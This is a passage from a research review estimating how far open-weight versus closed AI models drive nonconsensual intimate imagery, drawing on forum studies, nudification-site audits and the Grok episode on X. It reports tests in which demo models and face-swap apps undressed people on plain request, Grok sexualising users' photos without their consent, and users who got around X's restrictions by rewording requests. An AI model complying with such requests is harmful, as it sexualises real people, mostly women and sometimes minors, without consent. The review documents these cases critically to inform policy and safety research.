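Videos showed no such pattern. Wan made 61.0 per cent of the celebrity videos and 70.7 per cent of the others, probably because it can animate a single photo of anyone. Removing celebrity adapters from hosting sites would therefore do little to protect most of the private individuals on this board.

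A model's name doesn't show how the person who made a video accessed the model. Cui and colleagues quote prices for using a recent version of Wan through an API, so some of the Wan videos may have come from a service whose operator could have blocked them.

The evidence on child abuse imagery is less direct. In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) conclude that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They cite a 2024 IWF report, NCMEC's figures for 2024 and the study by Hawkins and colleagues, but the last two don't trace individual images to models.

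### How often a detector names the wrong model

Cui and colleagues chose Hive because an earlier comparison had found it the best automated tool for telling AI images from real ones. Identifying which model made an image is harder, and they don't report testing Hive on sexual images whose source model they already knew.

According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), OpenAI reported that its DALL-E 3 classifier wrongly attributed about 5 to 10 per cent of images from other AI models to DALL-E 3. The paper also lists SDXL among the generators that are hard to tell apart from DALL-E 3. Confusing the two matters here because SDXL is open-weight and DALL-E 3 is closed.

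Errors of this size would change the figures without overturning them. The share that a detector reports for Stable Diffusion depends on the true share, s, and on two kinds of accuracy:

reported share = s × share of Stable Diffusion images recognised + (1 − s) × share of other images mislabelled as Stable Diffusion

Nobody has published the detector's error rates for this material, so the ones used here are invented. If the detector recognised every Stable Diffusion image but also gave that label to 10 per cent of the others, a reported share of 42.4 per cent would mean a true share of 36 per cent. If it instead missed a fifth of the Stable Diffusion images and never mislabelled any others, the true share would be 53 per cent.

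*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a small neural network that identified the right model for 98.9 per cent of images in its developers' tests. It could also label an image as unknown when the image came from a generator it hadn't been trained on. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, always took the top-ranked model, however low its score, so they could have counted images from a new model that their detector wasn't trained on as an older model's.

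Images on a forum are also messier than those in a typical laboratory test. Makers combine tools, and websites may compress what users upload. A video may start from a picture that a different model made, in which case it is attributed to only one of the two models. Checking five frames helps if the detector's errors are random, but a detector misled by something about the video will probably make the same mistake on all five.

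Many makers use fine-tuned models, and *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (2026) explains that linking an image to one particular fine-tuned version is difficult with existing methods. This matters less for the shares above, which concern whole model families. But it means researchers can't yet say how many SDXL images came from person-specific adapters, or how much one modified version contributed. A hosting site would need this information to know whether deleting a certain model had prevented any images.

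### Skilled users share models, and others share links to apps

A forum where people discuss graphics cards and training methods is likely to attract users of open models. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see what people made with packaged services or shared in private groups. The 58 per cent share on this board could therefore be higher or lower than the share for NCII as a whole.

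Medeiros and colleagues show how much the tools vary between online communities. They also collected 78,308 posts and comments from six groups about AI-generated sexual content on a mainstream discussion site, covering the same 165 days as their data from the anonymous forum.

| | Anonymous forum | Mainstream site |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments | 282,154 | 78,308 |
| Mentions of the forum's most-discussed nudification model | 1,049 | 18 |
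| Posts mentioning a commercial nudification service | 284 | 3,683 |

Relative to the number of posts, mentions of the downloadable model were about 16 times as common on the anonymous forum as on the mainstream site, while mentions of commercial services were about 47 times as common on the mainstream site. The second ratio is only approximate because the researchers used different search terms in the two places.

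On the anonymous forum, guides that users reposted with every new thread led to 156 adapters depicting 141 famous women. The researchers found none depicting men. They also paraphrase one user who claimed to have trained adapters of every girl the user knew. One such claim is weak evidence, but counts on hosting sites would miss private models like these.

The mainstream groups instead linked to 54 commercial services. Two thirds of the posts that mentioned a service included a referral link, so these numbers, like the link counts from Lakatos, measure advertising better than they measure use.

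The split isn't absolute, because even forum users who can run their own models take an interest in closed ones. Of the forum's roughly 10,000 mentions of models, 12.9 per cent were of Grok and 11.7 per cent were of Stable Diffusion. These figures probably understate the role of open models, since people often refer to modified versions of Stable Diffusion by those versions' names. A mention may also be a complaint or a question. Users had a low opinion of the packaged services, though. About 30 per cent of reactions to links to them were negative, while nearly 90 per cent of reactions to shared adapters were positive.

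People without technical skill got little help on the forum. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of the 17,702 requests for images received a response. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, 23 per cent of requests received a matching image. The studies identified responses differently, but most requests on both boards went unfulfilled. People who got no image could give up, pay for a service or learn to make the images themselves.

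Some users did learn to make images. Of the 172 named users who posted images on the first board, 71 had started out in other roles. Before posting their first image, 40 of those 71 had exchanged messages with someone who gave technical advice. The advice may be why they started making images, or they may have sought it out because they had already decided to. More than 95 per cent of posts were anonymous, so these 71 may not be typical.

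The split by skill makes the packaged services crucial to estimating uplift. Few of their customers would ever have downloaded a model, but if the services run on open weights, the share of their images that depends on those weights could be as high as on the anonymous forum, or higher. The posts that Medeiros and colleagues collected can't settle this, but audits of the services might.

### Market shares of video models

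Kamachee and colleagues used a simpler method that doesn't require a detector, counting how often the names of video models appeared alongside sexual and non-sexual material. In October 2025 they picked ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month. They searched for each name in three general and three sexual discussion groups, and among the models on Civitai and on a site that archives its content. They also counted videos on Civitai by the model that made them.

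For each model, they divided its share of the sexual material by its share of the non-sexual material. Wan accounted for 40.08 per cent of the search results in the sexual groups and 15.79 per cent in the general ones:

40.08 ÷ 15.79 = 2.54

A ratio above 1 means a model is more prominent in sexual material than expected from its general popularity. The percentages in this table are shares of sexual material, and the ratios are in brackets.

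| Model family | Discussion groups | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 40.1% (2.54) | 62.0% (1.50) | 94.1% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% (1.90) | 7.8% (0.89) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% (0.70) | 15.9% (0.67) | 4.9% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (0.04) | 5.9% (2.33) | 1.0% (0.17) |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use all four model families disproportionately for sexual content. The evidence is convincing only for Wan, the one family with a ratio above 1 on every measure. Its ratio for videos is only slightly above 1, because Wan also made 91 per cent of the non-sexual videos. LTX-Video's ratio is above 1 on one measure and far below 1 on the other two.

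The choice of sites may have affected these results. The researchers looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups but kept only the few that let them count search results. Civitai is a site for sharing open models, so it's a poor place to look for videos from closed ones.

A larger problem is that not all sexual content is NCII. Kamachee and colleagues avoided searching for NCII, for legal and ethical reasons, and assumed that a model popular for sexual videos in general is also popular for sexual videos of real people. They acknowledge that cartoons could weaken this link, but none of the video models seemed to them to specialise in cartoons. Realistic videos of invented people would weaken it too, because a model could be excellent at making them but poor at preserving a real person's face, which someone making NCII needs it to do.

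The results from Cui and colleagues make the assumption more plausible for Wan. They examined videos from a board for requests about real people, using a different method a few months later, and Wan came first there too. The ranking of the other models is much less certain. Stable Video Diffusion led in the sexual discussion groups, but Cui and colleagues found Hunyuan in second place.

All ten families are open, so these market shares don't compare open models with closed ones. If Wan had made 94 per cent of the sexual videos from these families, but closed services had made ten times as many as all ten families combined, Wan's share of the total would be under 9 per cent. Kamachee and colleagues made one separate comparison with Grok, whose operator allowed some sexual video. In November 2025 Grok accounted for 12.7 per cent of the results in the sexual discussion groups, with a ratio of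 0.58, compared with 1.39 for Wan in the same analysis. They collected these figures about a month before the large-scale misuse of Grok's image editor began.

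## Audits of nudification services and free online demos

The forum users in these studies discuss models by name, but most people who make NCII probably use packaged services and never handle a model file. Researchers therefore have to study those services to find out how much of this abuse depends on open weights, and the operators have good reasons to reveal little.

### What customers of nudification websites get

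Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 nudification websites in July 2024 for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. They found the sites through lists from nonprofits and articles ranking the "top" services. They went through each site as a customer would, but stopped before uploading a photo or paying. They considered it unethical to send anyone's picture to these companies, so their findings describe what the sites advertise, which may be better than what customers receive.

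Eighteen of the 20 sites offered automatic undressing, one swapped faces, and one passed the photo to a person who did the work with AI tools. Nine sites also offered to show the person in the photo in a sexual act. Nineteen specialised in women. Only half mentioned that the user needs the consent of the person in the photo, and none had a way to verify it.

On the cheapest paid plans, the automated sites charged an average of 31 cents per image, with prices from 6 cents to $1. The site that used human workers charged at least $20, about 65 times that average. Eight sites offered free undressing but blurred the result or put a large watermark on it to encourage the user to pay.

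The sites require almost no skill. Twelve accepted a Google login, four let users start generating images without an account, and six never asked whether the user was an adult. Access had changed little by 2026. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and online abuse, covers 181 websites. Of the 163 apparently accessible from the UK, only two verified users' ages.

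Payment may be a bigger obstacle than skill. Seventeen of the 20 sites in the 2024 audit accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. Eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards. But ISD looked more closely at 28 popular sites and found that some showed customers an ordinary card checkout and converted the payment to cryptocurrency behind the scenes, so customers could buy images without knowing anything about cryptocurrency.

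Eight of the 20 sites also paid affiliates to find customers, and those that disclosed their terms gave affiliates 25 to 50 per cent of the revenue from new users. Five sold access to their model through an API, for $20 to $299, so that buyers could open their own nudification sites. Someone can therefore run such a site without having a model, which makes it harder to count how many services use open weights.

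### Traffic and revenue

Most traffic estimates come from Similarweb, which models visits instead of counting them directly. In an earlier ISD study, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, Puglielli and Craanen (2025) started with sites the organisation already knew and used Similarweb to find similar ones. For the 2026 report, ISD searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, collected links from social media, and checked by hand that each site could produce sexualised images. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, follows a smaller group of leading sites.

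| Source | Period | Websites | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos | September 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million unique visitors |
| Puglielli and Craanen | May 2025 | 31 | 20.7 million visits |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| ISD, all sites | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors |
| ISD, ten most popular sites | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | About 54 million visits |

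The figures in this table don't show a trend, because ISD's 2026 list includes face-swap, video and image-editing sites that weren't designed for nudification but lacked safeguards against it. Someone who used one of these sites to change the colour of a shirt would count as a visitor. Including them probably explains much of why ISD's ten most popular sites had about five times the traffic of Indicator's ten a few months earlier. Adding up each site's unique visitors also counts a person once for every site they visited. On the other hand, the total leaves out 21 of the 181 sites because Similarweb had no data for them.

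Indicator's comparison over time is more informative. Traffic to the ten sites it tracked rose by 4 per cent in six months, which suggests a steady business rather than a rapidly growing one. The sites' own figures are less trustworthy. One site advertises more than 100,000 daily users, according to an article the 2024 audit team wrote for USENIX, a computing association.

About half of the visits to ISD's ten most popular sites were direct, meaning the visitor didn't arrive through a search engine or a link. Many of these visitors had probably used the site before. Display ads accounted for under 3 per cent of visits, though some direct visitors may have first heard of a site through an ad. Operators evidently still think ads are worth buying. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026) documents ads that ran despite Meta's ban, and Indicator found more than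 25,000 in 2025.

The most widely quoted revenue figure, up to $36 million a year, comes from *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025), a joint investigation with Lakatos as lead author. The investigators reviewed 85 websites by hand and combined their findings with data from several outside platforms. The $36 million is the top of their estimate, and nobody outside the companies has seen the accounts.

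Dividing this figure by the average price from the 2024 audit gives a very rough idea of how many images customers may be buying:

$36 million ÷ $0.31 ≈ 116 million images a year

The true number could be much lower, because some customers never use all their credits and videos may cost more than still images. At $1 per image, the same revenue would pay for 36 million images. But even a tenth of the estimated revenue would pay for about 32,000 images a day at the average price, while the board that Cui and colleagues studied received fewer than 600 items a day. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the board's count includes only items people posted, and buyers may keep most of their images private. Still, the comparison suggests that packaged services could account for far more images than the forums where researchers have traced models.

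Other revenue figures are harder to use. Patane reports that one prominent service claims its affiliates have earned $2.6 million, but couldn't verify the figure, which the service uses to recruit more affiliates. ISD describes a programme that reports the same total and pays affiliates up to 40 per cent of revenue. If both accounts are accurate and describe the same service, affiliates alone brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

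ISD cites the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, which in January 2026 identified 55 mobile apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could remove clothing from photos of women. Together they had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. These totals cover all uses of the apps, and with so many downloads, most users probably wanted them for something other than nudification. By June, ISD could no longer find apps in either store that openly advertised nudification.

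### Which models the services run

The number of images made with open weights depends on what these companies run on their servers, which none of these audits examined. Gibson and colleagues report that "many" of the 20 sites mention being built on open-source models, but they don't give a number, although they count nearly everything else about the sites. A site's description of its own technology is also marketing, and "open-source" could refer to Stable Diffusion or to older face-swapping or inpainting software.

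ISD says that nudification tools are "typically" built on models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. But its researchers didn't generate any images, and they based their description of the tools' output quality on operators' claims and other people's work. Patane didn't test any services either. Report after report says the industry relies on open models, but this adds little evidence because none of the researchers examined the models.

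There are good reasons to believe the claim anyway. A nudification company needs a model that produces nudity on every request. An open-weight model costs nothing to download, other people have already adapted many versions to sexual content, and the developer can't withdraw it. A company that depended on a closed model would have to disguise its requests and could suddenly lose its product if the developer noticed.

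The freelance market provides some indirect support. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, a study of the freelancing site Fiverr, found 593 listings for AI-enabled sexual content. Some sellers offered to train custom adapters for explicit images. These sellers almost certainly use open-weight models, because mainstream closed services are unlikely to allow such training. They aren't nudification websites, though, and many of their customers may want pictures of invented people or of themselves.

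Operators also have alternatives to open-weight generators. In 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion, DeepNude undressed people in photos with a model trained for that purpose, so a small company could build a specialised model without a general open-weight generator. Ding and colleagues note that people can also make NCII with closed models from several large companies, through a chatbot or a programming interface. A nudification site could pass its customers' photos to such a model without telling them. If several sites buy access from the same supplier, they may all depend on one model that their operators did not choose.

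The available technical data mostly describe the services' websites. From the sites' source code, Mantzarlis and Lakatos concluded that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites they examined. ISD found that 58 per cent of the 181 sites in its sample were served through Cloudflare. These findings show which companies deliver the web pages, but an operator can run the image model on another company's computers or pay someone else to run it.

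ISD's data also suggest there are fewer operators than websites. Nine domains led to the same internet address and used identical icons, and other sites shared contact emails or terms of service. If a few companies make most of the images, investigators could learn which models produce most of them by examining only a few systems. But they would first have to find the owners, and privacy services hid the registration details of 80 per cent of the domains. In CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says*, a researcher from the investigative group Bellingcat says it isn't clear who runs one of the most popular services, which uses intermediary websites to mislead payment companies.

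A seized server could show whether an individual service runs a model itself or sends requests to someone else's, since it would hold the model files or records of the requests. Documents disclosed in a lawsuit could show the same. Invoices from cloud providers would be weaker evidence, because they would show that an operator rented graphics processors but not necessarily what it ran on them.

Researchers could try to identify a site's model without a court's help by submitting an AI-generated picture of an invented person and analysing the result. But undressing usually edits only part of a photo, and the detector that Cui and colleagues used can't reliably trace partly edited images. Watermarks may be more useful. Seven sites in the 2024 audit watermarked images unless the customer paid for the highest tier, and Gibson and colleagues suggest that regulators could use these marks to identify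 which sites produce the most reported abuse. If investigators also knew which model each site ran, they could connect victims' reports to a type of model.

Most nudification services probably run on open weights, but for now this is an inference based mainly on the companies' incentives and marketing. These audits provide no basis for estimating the percentage that do.

This uncertainty matters because packaged services probably produce the most images, so they could account for the largest part of the uplift from open weights. The calculation from earlier needs one more term:

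uplift through services = images sold × share made with open weights × (1 − share that would have been made anyway)

The audits don't rule out either a large or a small contribution from open models. Suppose customers buy 10 million images a year. If open models make 90 per cent of them, and a fifth of those would have been made without open models, then open models add 7.2 million images. If they make half, and four fifths of those would have been made without them, they add 1 million.

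The last term also works differently here than on a forum. If a model becomes unavailable, someone who runs it at home has to find a replacement, but a website's customer may not have to do anything, because the operator can switch to another model. An operator with millions of dollars in revenue has the money and the motive to train a specialised model or find a way into a closed one. Estimating uplift therefore requires knowing what both operators and their customers would do without open weights.

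### Free demos on Hugging Face

The models behind the free demos on Hugging Face, which the company calls Spaces, are easier to identify. A demo's creator publishes a program that runs a model, and anyone can use it in a web browser. Hugging Face hosted about 1.5 million of these demos in July 2026. Its rules prohibit sexual content made without consent. For the AI Forensics report *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the demos' safeguards and examined the models behind them and what people ask them to do.

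The first test drew on the most-liked demos for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. A language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent contained any check on the finished output, and none checked the user's text or photo. The language model may have misread some of the code. A demo without checks also won't necessarily undress anyone, because the developer may have trained the underlying model to refuse.

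The second test, the one in the OECD's incident monitor, addressed this possibility. Bouchaud and Semenzin took the nine models behind the image-editing demos that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant, gave each an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it in plain words to undress the person. Seven of the nine did so. The test used only one picture and one request, and another photo might have changed the result for a model or two. But the researchers used no adapter and didn't try to bypass safeguards, so a person with no technical skill could have done the same.

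In the third test, they put their own image-editing demos on the site for a week and recorded what people asked for. The demos generated nothing and returned an error to every user. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They classed 73 per cent of these as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photo, which is about 655 requests, or 61 per cent of the total. Of the people targeted, 95 per cent were women, and 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests targeted minors.

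Only 3.6 per cent of all requests concerned someone recognisable, such as a celebrity. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern in early 2026, when most requests on the board they studied concerned private individuals. Both findings differ greatly from the pattern on Civitai, with its celebrity adapters. But the researchers couldn't tell how many of the uploaded photos showed real people, because a picture of an invented woman would look much the same, and undressing her wouldn't be NCII.

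To protect its staff, AI Forensics had another AI model classify the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. They don't report how often the model was wrong. They also collected no information about users, so 1,081 requests could have come from 1,000 people or from 100. The error message may also have affected the results, because someone who badly wanted a sexual image might have reworded the request and retried several times, while someone who wanted to remove a background might have gone straight to another tool. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't correct for this, since reworded requests would still be counted.

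Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they didn't advertise their demos as suitable for sexual content. The share may well be higher on demos that are advertised that way. But people whose requests mainstream editors block have more reason to try unfamiliar demos than people with ordinary requests, who can use any mainstream editor. The share could therefore be high for image-editing demos in general and still be a poor estimate of the share in image editing elsewhere.

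These tests give much more direct evidence than the nudification websites do that popular editing models will undress people on request and that unskilled users want them to. But the researchers could not track what users did after receiving an error message. They may have given up, paid a nudification service or tried a closed chatbot. A future study could ask users what they planned to do next, although few would probably answer honestly.

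Hugging Face can inspect and shut down demos that run on its computers. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests demos and identifies those that can produce NCII. Using the prototype across the site would take away a free and easy option from people who can't run models themselves.

### Face-swap apps not marketed for nudity

Some people who lost access to a nudification site could turn to an ordinary face-swap app. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) found 420 apps in the Apple and Google app stores and tested the 155 that worked and let users choose both the face picture and the body picture. Most of the others lacked this feature or had technical problems.

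The researchers used four pairs of AI-generated pictures, one pair each for a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman. Each pair had one picture of a clothed person's face and one of a nude body.

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four nude swaps | 68 | 41 | 109 (70%) |
| Allowed some of them | 7 | 9 | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all four | 10 | 20 | 30 (19%) |

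None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nudification. Most advertised entertainment, swaps with celebrities or jokes among friends, so removing apps that call themselves "nudifiers" would leave them all in place. Developers can build a working filter, since 30 apps refused every nude swap. Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, and Daffalla and colleagues suggest that this may explain why its apps did better than Apple's, which had no equivalent rule. Popular apps were no more likely to refuse than obscure ones.

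Of the 16 apps with partial protection, eight failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. That is a small number, but it fits earlier research in which nudity filters worked less well for some skin tones. A developer who tested a filter only on pictures of light-skinned people might not notice the problem.

About half of the apps that allowed every swap charged for the feature, at an average of $5.47, roughly the price of 18 images from a nudification website. The apps let a user put a colleague's face on a nude body without any technical skill. The user supplies the nude picture, so the app doesn't need a generator that can produce nudity. Face-swap apps are therefore a realistic substitute for services built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, and their availability reduces the number of images that depend on those models.

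How much it reduces the harm depends on how convincing the swaps are. Daffalla and colleagues recorded whether each app completed the swap, but not whether the result would fool anybody. A swap puts the person's face on somebody else's body, and the pose and lighting may not match. An image editor changes only the clothes in the colleague's own photo, keeping her posture and her living room behind her. People who know her may find that much harder to dismiss as a fake.

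## Closed services as a comparison: the Grok case

Face-swap apps can replace part of what open-weight generators do. A closed image generator could replace nearly all of it if its operator let people edit photos of strangers without restriction. The closed-only baseline therefore depends on how well operators would prevent such use, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and xAI's Grok suggest very different answers.

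### DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in April 2022, had safeguards beyond the filters already described. According to Kamachee and colleagues, independent testers looked for ways to misuse the model, users had to register with a verified email address and state what they wanted it for, and OpenAI kept updating the system as problems emerged. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 for NCII at scale.

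The lack of known misuse of DALL-E 2 is encouraging, but few people had a reason to keep trying to get past its filters. From August 2022, anyone it refused could download Stable Diffusion instead. If closed services had been the only option, the people it refused would probably have tried much harder. DALL-E 2 was available for about four months before Stable Diffusion's release, but that is a short time for a hobbyist community to form.

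### How the images spread on X

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. A user can mention the account in a reply to somebody else's photo and ask it to change the photo, and Grok posts the altered picture publicly. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to the separate Grok.com site in August 2025, and requests on X to undress people escalated throughout December. Newswav reports that on 29 December X offered users a feature for altering real photos. Two days later, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

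Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold increase, according to the *New York Times* analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The new feature and the publicity came so close together that these totals don't show how much each contributed.

Plain requests worked, so users needed no skill or workarounds, and at first they needed no subscription. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and found that at least a quarter asked for an image. About 95 per cent of the posts were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of those, someone else had written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions to the chatbot, so they don't measure consent, but they fit many women's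 reports of finding altered versions of their photos in the replies, where their followers could see them.

Bouchaud also collected 20,000 of the images, requested by about 8,500 users. The collection was incomplete, so it understates how active each user was, but most of it can't have come from a small group of dedicated makers, as most of the material on MrDeepFakes did. A Google model recognised a public figure in only 6 per cent of the images. Most of the others probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers, much like the photos people uploaded to the test demos on Hugging Face.

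### What the estimates count

Bouchaud, the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexual by using AI models to classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's counts.

| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
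|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexual images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Men, women or children in a sexual position, in revealing clothing including swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

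The estimates are closer than they look. Women made up 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, so about 43 per cent of all its images showed a woman dressed that way. This is close to the 41 per cent from Conger and colleagues. The CCDH figure is higher at least partly because it includes men and children.

None of these figures is a count of nudes. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nudity but complied when users asked for revealing clothes. The three million images therefore include many people in bikinis, some of whom may have requested the picture themselves or already been wearing a bikini in the original. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH didn't say how many images lacked consent. Putting a colleague in a transparent bikini without asking her is still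 abuse, but the total is too broad to use as a count of NCII because it also includes Musk's joke about himself.

Some later accounts overstate the findings. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Bouchaud's study as showing that most use of Grok was undressing people without their consent. But Bouchaud measured what people in the generated images were wearing, and only some requests to Grok were for images. The estimate for children is also imprecise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and extrapolated to 23,338. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and classifier errors would widen that range. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports this estimate as "at least" 23,000 items of child sexual abuse material,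 although CCDH's definition includes swimwear and the legal definition may not.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Indicator reports the same number as the total for the whole day. Bloomberg's hourly figure must be closer, because 4.4 million images in nine days is about 20,000 an hour, and 41 per cent of that is about 8,400. Indicator also quotes a much lower estimate from the detection company Copyleaks, roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute. Copyleaks called this estimate conservative, and it covers only the images the company observed on 31 December, when the surge had barely begun.

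### What X changed

X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers late on 8 January. Subscribers requested 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics. But Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) found that the standalone Grok app still let people generate pictures for free.

About a week later, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use Grok's account to edit images to put real people in revealing clothing. DW also quotes a promise to block the generation of such images where they are illegal. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 15 January, staff at the technology news site The Verge could still edit images in this way.

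Even so, AI Forensics found that the share of images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall must have come before X announced the second restriction, so X had either begun blocking requests without announcing it or lost the users who made most of them.

A rough calculation shows how much the two changes could have achieved together. Grok had been posting about 489,000 images a day. If subscribers carried on at their old rate and few people paid to join them, the number of images showing people in minimal attire would have changed as follows:

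before: 489,000 × 50% ≈ 245,000 a day

after: 489,000 × 22% × 10% ≈ 11,000 a day

That is a fall of about 95 per cent in under two weeks, but it counts only what Grok posted on X. The remaining 11,000 would still be a lot compared with the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, which received fewer than 600 items a day, though those were far more explicit.

Users could also get around the restrictions by asking for slightly different images or using another xAI product. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January, Grok was mostly ignoring requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still generated sexual content in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. It doesn't describe the conversations as a random sample, so they show what Grok would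 produce but not how often people asked for it.

Problems continued well after January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a WIRED investigation. xAI removed the links that WIRED had found. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users explicitly said that the subjects hadn't consented.

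### What regulators did

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January but decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It could examine Grok's activity on X, but not what xAI offered elsewhere. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had reached no finding by then. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

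The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She also cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission's investigation was still pending on 3 December 2026.

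A new EU ban on nudification took effect the day before. It bars companies from placing AI systems on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The ban could force lenient operators to behave more like strict ones, but it is too new for there to be evidence of this.

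X introduced its most important restrictions within days of the first investigations, long before any regulator could have imposed a penalty. The investigations may have contributed, along with the public outcry and the blocking of Grok in two countries. Regulators could put pressure on X because one company controlled the account, whereas no single company controls downloaded weights.

### Refusals at other closed services

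Grok may be unusually lenient, so it matters how its competitors respond to the same requests. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's finding that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. This shows that some requests succeeded, but calculating a refusal rate would also require knowing how many failed.

Smaller closed services vary widely in what they allow, and most of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested allowed every nude swap. The large chatbot companies probably do better because they have more staff and more to lose, though the Grok case shows that a large company can also fail to prevent this imagery.

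A refusal test also has to separate kinds of request. A test limited to nudity requests might have given Grok's X account a good score in the same week that the account posted over a million sexualised images of women. A useful audit would send the same plain requests to every leading service each month, using pictures of invented people, and report separate rates for swimwear, underwear and nudity. It would need to cover each way of reaching the model, because Grok behaved differently on X and on its own website. In February, Ofcom announced an audit of X and of Grok on X, using accounts and devices it managed itself. If Ofcom publishes the results, they could supply some of these figures.

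### Comparing Grok with open models

Grok's 4.4 million images can't be compared directly with the 14.9 million downloads of celebrity models from Civitai, because images and downloads are different units. The two totals also cover different periods, nine days for Grok and two years for Civitai.

Conger and colleagues compare Grok with the videos on MrDeepFakes. That comparison is also flawed, because one of those videos might take days to make and show explicit sex, whereas a Grok picture took a one-sentence prompt and might show a bikini. TechSpot contrasts Oh's count of 6,700 images an hour with an average of 79 on other leading sites. But nudification services deliver most of their images privately, so Oh couldn't have counted them.

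The earlier estimate that those services sell 116 million images a year, or about 320,000 a day, is a better comparison, though a very rough one. At its height, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so a single closed chatbot may have briefly approached the output of the whole nudification industry. CCDH's three million images equal less than 3 per cent of the industry's estimated annual total, or about a quarter if actual sales are a tenth of the estimate. The industry's images are also more likely to be nudes.

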